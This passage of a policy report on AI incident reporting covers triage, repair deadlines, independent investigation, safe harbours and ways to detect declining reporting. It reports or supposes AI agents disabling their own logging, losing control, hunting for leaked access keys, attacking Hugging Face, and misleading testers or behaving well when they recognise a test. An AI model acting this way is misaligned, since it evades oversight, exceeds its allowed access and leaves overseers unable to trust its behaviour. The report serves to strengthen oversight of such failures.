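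Some of the disclosures had serious consequences, including paused training, a lawsuit and a new demand from the White House. Victims, journalists, outside evaluators, an attorney general and politicians brought about these consequences, and California's reporting channel played no visible part. Similarly, public complaints in China moved regulators more than private ones did. Relying on publicity means that incidents nobody hears about have no consequences.

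It also makes the consequences hard to predict. A company couldn't have guessed that a break-in at Hugging Face would fall below the threshold of an AI safety law, or that 20 unprocessed visa forms would lead to a national demand for incident reports. A cautious lawyer who can't tell how the government will react to a disclosure is likely to assume the worst.

In early December the lawsuit against OpenAI was less than three weeks old, so it was too soon to tell whether it had changed how openly companies disclose incidents. If it makes them less open, they would probably first stop posting about incidents that affected nobody outside the company, because no outsider would notice the omission.

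## Designing AI incident and near-miss reporting that stays credible

Researchers, an industry alliance and the state of California have proposed improvements to AI incident reporting. Most of their proposals are more specific about who should report than about what the reporter should get back.

### What the proposals would do with a report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares American reporting systems in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. It describes each system by seven design choices: whether the system is for learning or for holding companies to account; who sends and receives reports; whether the reports concern safety, security or people's rights; how close to harm an event must come to be reportable; whether reporting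 is compulsory; who may know the reporter's name; and what the receiving body does after it gets a report.

For the last choice, Wei and Heim list sharing the information with other bodies, publishing it, auditing the company and taking regulatory action, but not replying to the person who reported.

Like the Institute of Medicine, they think learning and accountability usually need separate systems. For learning, they cite Shrishak's 2023 proposal for a voluntary AI reporting system modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. But they doubt the model would transfer easily. AI companies compete fiercely and have almost no unions to help run such a system, and their products cause harm in many industries. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined the railway version of NASA's system by 2022, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

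GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, makes the strongest proposals for follow-up. Companies would have to plan how to fix failures, and someone would check that they had made the fixes. Serious incidents and near misses would get an independent investigation. GovAI points out that OpenAI notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but that EU rules don't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

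California may soon go further than SB 53. In November 2026, a state agency recommended wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

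The table also includes four other proposals. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) advise California on how to implement SB 53. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft plan from an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) summarise their memo responding to New York's new law. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining compulsory, voluntary and public reporting.

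| Proposal | What it would collect | What would follow a report |
|---|---|---|
| Shrishak's aviation model | Voluntary reports | Shared learning |
| GovAI | Incidents and near misses, including during training, testing and internal use | Independent investigation of serious cases, repair plans with checks, lessons for the industry |
| Governor of California | More kinds of safety incident | Shutdown in an emergency |
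| Singer and colleagues | Enough information on serious incidents | Triage, which they call an important early design choice |
| SAFE, according to Muncaster | Confidential reports of security incidents and near misses | Notice to affected organisations, joint analysis, published guidance |
| Matias and Zhang | Incidents anywhere in the supply chain | Analysis to a common standard |
| CSET | Compulsory, voluntary and public reports | Investigation of significant incidents by an independent board |

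None of these headline recommendations promises an answer to each person who reports, although that is the cheapest part of follow-up.

### An answer to every report

When an engineer tells a government office that an AI agent switched off its logging, the office's software can send her a receipt at once. The dated slip that NASA returns to pilots who file safety reports is a good precedent, because a pilot can use it to prove that she filed in time for immunity. For an AI company, a receipt could also set the date from which the office's own deadlines run. The practice doesn't depend on anything specific to aviation, so it transfers well. But a receipt doesn't show that anyone read the report, and it shouldn't be expected to keep people reporting by itself.

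The office should then give the engineer a decision and a reason for it, perhaps within 30 days. It might investigate, ask the company to fix the problem, wait to see whether it happens again, or close the case. Hospital staff often complain that they never get feedback, and residents of Kampala reported more when the city replied to them and cleaned up. However, no experiment in the earlier sections isolated the effect of explaining why nothing will happen, so the benefit of doing this is an assumption, though explaining takes little effort.

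The reason also has to address the hazard, unlike the FAA's reason for refusing to mark hotspots on the helicopter chart.

What worked for nurses and residents probably applies to engineers and outside testers, who also report problems that somebody else has to fix. It is less certain to apply to companies, which must weigh penalties and lawsuits. Even so, some railways left their reporting system, which suggests that companies can also give up on one that seems useless.

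OpenAI already has a partial version of this process. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee may flag a case of model misbehaviour, which safety and alignment teams then assign to one of three tracks. The company aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer. An employee who wants an incident disclosed but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

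OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports, including one about a model that searched public code for leaked access keys. The scheme is voluntary, and its deadlines are for telling the public about an incident, not for fixing the model. Employees' appeals also stay inside the company, so an employee who thinks senior leaders are the problem needs a channel outside it.

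### A triage example

Suppose a government office receives 1,000 reports a year and can investigate 200. That many reports is plausible if they include near misses, since OpenAI alone reportedly acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times.

An investigation takes 40 hours, and reading a report and explaining a decision to the reporter takes one. The office therefore needs 1,000 hours to answer everybody and 8,000 for investigations, or 9,000 in total. That is between five and six full-time staff. The other 800 reporters can still get something useful:

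| What the office does with the report | Reports | What the reporter hears | Reports followed by a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigates it | 200 | The findings and what changed | 100 |
| Adds it to an investigation of the same hazard | 300 | The same findings, and what her report added | 150 |
| Sends it to the company with a date for a reply | 250 | The company's answer | 150 |
| Records it and watches for a pattern | 150 | Why there is no investigation yet, and what would start one | 0 |
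| Closes it or passes it to another body | 100 | The reason, or whom to contact | 0 |

If the office replied only to the 200 people whose reports it investigated, 100 of the 1,000 reporters would hear about a change, compared with 400 if it replied to everyone. In the earlier worked example, a nurse with no sense of duty would report only if the chance of a correction was at least 30%. An engineer facing the same trade-off would stop reporting at 10% and continue at 40%, although the number of investigations is the same. The 10% and 40% are invented, but any office that receives several reports of one hazard can credit everyone who reported it when it fixes the hazard.

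Now suppose a legislature lowers the reporting threshold to include more near misses but does not hire anyone. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in medicine happen up to 300 times as often as harm. At that rate, ten harmful AI incidents a year would come with up to 3,000 near misses, so assume that reports triple from 1,000 to 3,000. Assume also that 200 of the original 1,000 reports deserved an investigation, and that 50 of the extra 2,000 do.

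If the office insists on 200 investigations, it has 1,000 hours left for reading, enough for a third of the reports. If it picks that third at random, it will see only about 83 of the 250 serious cases, whereas it used to see all 200. The lower threshold has made the office less likely to notice a serious hazard, and the 2,000 people whose reports go unread learn that nobody answers.

The office would do better to read every report. That takes 3,000 hours and leaves enough time for 150 investigations, so 100 serious cases still go uninvestigated. To answer everyone and investigate all 250 serious cases, it would need 13,000 hours, or about two and a half more people. Legislators who follow GovAI's advice to include near misses should fund those extra staff in the same bill.

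A clear threshold also saves time. Wei and Heim suggest lists of reportable events as one option, and the Ontario obstetric staff found theirs useful. Such a list could include "an agent disabled monitoring", so that nobody would have to judge whether the risk of catastrophe had risen materially. Vague rules encourage evasion. When the regulator asked American carmakers about faults, they denied that the faults were safety-related, and one carmaker later recalled vehicles for those same faults.

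Narrow exemptions cause similar trouble. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 study by Kesari of state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from reporting. Companies did not report some thefts in which the thief had also taken the key. States that closed the loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. This is an analogy, but an AI company could exploit a badly drafted definition in the same way.

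### More reporters and machine-written reports

Accepting reports from more people adds as much work as lowering the threshold does, but there is still a good case for it. Matias and Zhang argue that laws based on the computing power used to train a model miss much of the risk from agents, and they want reports from companies throughout the supply chain, including those that deploy the agents. The developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, may never learn what its users' agents did. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices.

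Aviation provides some evidence for collecting incident reports from many sources. According to Wei and Heim, one study estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Using several sources also makes sense for AI incidents, but the 91% estimate doesn't carry over to them, because a bird strike is much easier to recognise than an agent that has concealed a mistake.

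People who report incidents need one obvious place to send their reports. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of oil spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each to the right agency. By contrast, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a similar clearing house for AI. They write that outside researchers often don't report flaws at all, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several.

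Machine-written reports are a harder problem. Software reduces the burden of reporting (*c* in the formula) almost to zero, so a monitoring program can file a thousand reports overnight, whether or not they are useful. An office that spends an hour on each one will have no time to read the engineer's report.

CSET recommends exploring automated data collection, which makes sense for frequent, similar events. Radar counted close encounters near Washington much better than pilots' reports did. But the office should keep automated records separate from reports that people write. Software can count and group the automated records. If a company wants a person to review one, it can name an employee who has read it and thinks it matters.

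An AI model could help find duplicate reports, but it shouldn't make the final decision to close a report, especially one about itself. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding some results over others, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists lack reliable ways to minimise this.

### Deadlines for fixing the problem

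California sets no deadline for fixing the cause of an incident. The evidence that deadlines would help is indirect. In Buenos Aires, repairs had no detectable effect on later complaints when residents had already waited more than eight months. By analogy, engineers may react the same way to a very late fix.

AI failures can also be harder to fix than pavements. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told Muncaster that if a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have had, "there's no patch to issue". Wei and Heim similarly argue that AI failures are probabilistic, so a developer can't always remove one by changing the model.

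Two deadlines therefore make sense. The company should contain the hazard within days, for example by moving the agent's log to a machine the agent can't reach. Human-factors specialists trust this kind of fix most. The company could then have a few months to show that the model itself behaves better.

Showing that a fix worked takes a lot of testing. If the agent used to switch off its logging in one run out of 200, ten clean runs are almost no evidence that it has stopped. The company would need about 600 clean runs in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is now below one in 200. Even then, the agent might have behaved well because it recognised the test.

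Companies will sometimes have good reasons for needing more time to fix a problem. The office could grant it and tell the person who reported the problem. It could also publish the number of overdue fixes at each company, which would put some pressure on companies even if the office had no power to order a fix.

California's proposed shutdown power is for emergencies. If companies think a frank report of a near miss could lead to a shutdown, they will have a reason to play down the near miss. Some of Gujarat's dirtiest plants apparently avoided filing audits when a bad result could get their electricity cut off. California should therefore say in advance what could trigger a shutdown, and make clear that hiding a danger won't make a shutdown less likely.

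### Independent investigation of the gravest cases

The best evidence for independent investigation also comes from Gujarat, where auditors reported much more truthfully once plants no longer chose or paid them and engineers rechecked some of their work. An AI company that chose and paid its own investigator would create the same conflict of interest, so this lesson applies well to AI incidents.

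California has recently passed two laws that could help. According to the Governor of California, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. If companies can choose their own auditor from the registry, they can still pick the most lenient one. The state could instead assign an investigator after each serious incident and bill the industry.

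Investigators may lack good methods. The engineers in Gujarat could measure a chimney again, but no instrument shows why a model broke into a website. Wei and Heim say researchers have not agreed on methods for investigating AI incidents, and Matias and Zhang say the same of standards for analysing them. The NTSB is therefore a good guide to making investigators independent, but a weaker guide to how they should investigate AI incidents. It has no regulatory authority, and Wei and Heim note that companies are more willing to take part in its investigations because they get access to information.

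Investigators also need evidence to be preserved. GovAI proposes specifying which data developers must keep and requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it. Better tracing could have helped Hugging Face in July, when it knew that an agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. According to Hoefer, the voluntary federal guidance recommends that companies keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did. These safeguards matter most when an agent switches off its own logging.

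The office should investigate some reports besides those that look worst. It could reserve 20 of its 200 investigations for reports picked at random from the 800 it would otherwise set aside. If three of the 20 turn out to be serious, roughly 120 of the 800 might be, and the office needs to sort its reports differently. Twenty cases give only a rough estimate, but without them the office would discover its sorting mistakes only after a disaster.

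Conflicts of interest are another difficulty, because the field is small and people move between organisations. *Trust but Verify* discloses that, between their work on the report and its publication, one writer joined Anthropic, another joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser joined OpenAI. An investigator in the same position might have to examine the work of a former colleague or a future employer. Matias and Zhang call for strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. A ban on investigators joining a company for a year or two after investigating it would be a reasonable start.

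### Publishing lessons and keeping secrets

TWA's pilots died in a crash on a mountain that another airline had already warned its own crews about. AI companies could repeat each other's mistakes in the same way, and most would rather not publish details of their systems.

AI companies have already agreed to share some information privately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the industry's safety body, argues that managing these risks requires getting timely, usable information to the right people. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, describes an agreement under which firms including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI can share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but says it is unclear how they use it. Outsiders therefore can't tell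 whether a warning shared under the agreement has ever led a company to change anything.

SAFE would be more open about its results. Companies would report in confidence, but the exchange could publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for others to use. Its founders want independent governance so that no single company controls the findings. Krell thinks reports of near misses would be the most valuable, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news.

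Secrecy can justify withholding some details of an incident, but not the lesson. Wei and Heim distinguish security flaws, which an attacker could exploit, from safety hazards, which other developers need to know about. The case of the logging agent could be published in two sentences: "An agent that could edit its own settings turned off logging during a long task. Moving the log to another machine prevented a repeat." This summary reveals no code and probably doesn't identify the company. If a lesson would also help attackers, the office could warn developers privately and publish once they have had time to act.

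### Protection for reporters and penalties for concealment

Companies worry that a frank report will end up in court. Wei and Heim mention a survey in which 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report if the law kept reports out of lawsuits. They also warn that companies afraid of litigation may write less down, and mandatory reporting can't recover evidence that nobody recorded.

GovAI suggests piloting "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal from the AI policy institute IAPS, combines legal protection for those who report with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The main objection is that such protection would give immunity to some of the world's most powerful companies.

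Kaplow and Shavell's model shows how much leniency is necessary. Suppose the penalty for hiding an incident is $10 million and the chance of detection is 5%. The expected penalty for staying silent is then $500,000, so a company will report only if reporting costs it no more than that. If a report would add $1 million to the company's expected losses from lawsuits, the company will stay silent even if the government doesn't fine it for reported incidents. But if audits raise the chance of detection to 25%, the expected penalty rises to $2.5 million. The government can then allow the lawsuits, fine the company up to $1.5 million for a reported incident, and still expect it to report.

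A government that audits well can therefore be less generous. The same arithmetic applies to AI companies and chemical companies, though nobody knows the chance of detecting a hidden AI incident.

A safe harbour for AI reports also needs limits, as NASA's immunity has. It could keep the report itself out of court but let victims sue on other evidence. It could also lapse if the company misses its deadline for a fix, so a company could not report the same hazard six times and stay protected throughout.

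Individual employees need a different kind of protection. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but perhaps a dozen people know about a particular test of an unreleased model, so a manager could guess which engineer wrote a report even with the name removed. Wei and Heim note that people fear exposure even in anonymous systems, and that investigators can't easily ask an anonymous reporter for more details.

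It is safer to assume that the company will work out who reported. Protection then has to come from rules that apply even if everybody knows the reporter's name, such as a ban on retaliation with penalties large enough to deter it, and a written list of what staff may tell the office and outside evaluators. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows why the list should exist before anyone needs it. Outside testers need protection too. Longpre and Appel point out that the law does little to protect independent researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

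These protections should not cover anyone who hides an incident. If the company reports late because a manager suppressed the engineer's warning, the company should lose its protection, but the engineer should keep hers.

### How to tell when reporting is declining

Immunity can keep the number of reports high even when nobody acts on them, so an office that offers it needs better measures than a count. Five would be useful together:

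| Measure | Warning sign | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a reasoned reply | Replies take longer, especially the slowest tenth | Counting automatic receipts as replies |
| Share of reports followed by a change | The share falls | Counting an email reminder as a change |
| Repeat reporting | Fewer people report again within a year | Enthusiasts who report whatever happens |
| Near misses per harmful incident | The ratio falls | More capable agents doing more damage |
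| Completeness | Logs or audits contain more events that nobody reported | Audits that find too few events |

The first two describe the office's own work, so they can reveal problems before reporters lose patience. If replies that used to take 20 days now take 90, the office can tell that it is understaffed before the number of reports falls.

Repeat reporting is closer to what the experiments measured. An office could run the experiment that hospitals lack by sending a decision to 800 different people whose reports it doesn't investigate, giving a randomly chosen half a fuller explanation, and counting how many in each group report again within a year. With 400 people in each group, it could reliably detect a rise from 20% to 30%, about the size of the effect on earlier recruits in Kampala. It would need to leave out people who had no further incidents to report, or at least check that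 the two groups had similar opportunities to report.

The ratio of near misses to harm needs more careful interpretation. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Nobody knows the normal proportions for AI, so an office can only compare its own figures over time. Suppose it receives 600 near-miss reports and 20 reports of harm in one year, then 200 and 20 in the next. People may be reporting fewer of the near misses they see, as the theory predicts. But agents may also have become better at getting past the last safeguard, so events that would once have been near misses now do harm. The office would have to check the logs to find out which.

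The AI industry could do better than other fields at checking logs for unreported incidents, because companies can record nearly everything an agent does. The inspectors who measured harm in American hospitals had to rely on what doctors and nurses had written down. An independent auditor could take a random sample of an AI company's logged runs, look for events that should have been reported, and check how many were.

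The sample has to be large. If the auditor finds 12 such events and the company had reported three of them, estimated completeness is 25%, but the true figure could be from about 5% to 57%. With 120 events, of which the company had reported 30, the range narrows to roughly 18% to 34%. The auditor also needs to know that she has all the logs, since Anthropic's search of its own transcripts missed a batch. Comparing the list of transcripts with records of computing use could show whether any runs are missing.

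Publishing these five figures exposes an office's own failures, so few offices will volunteer to do it. California's law, for example, does not require the state's annual summary of AI incidents to include how many companies got a reply.
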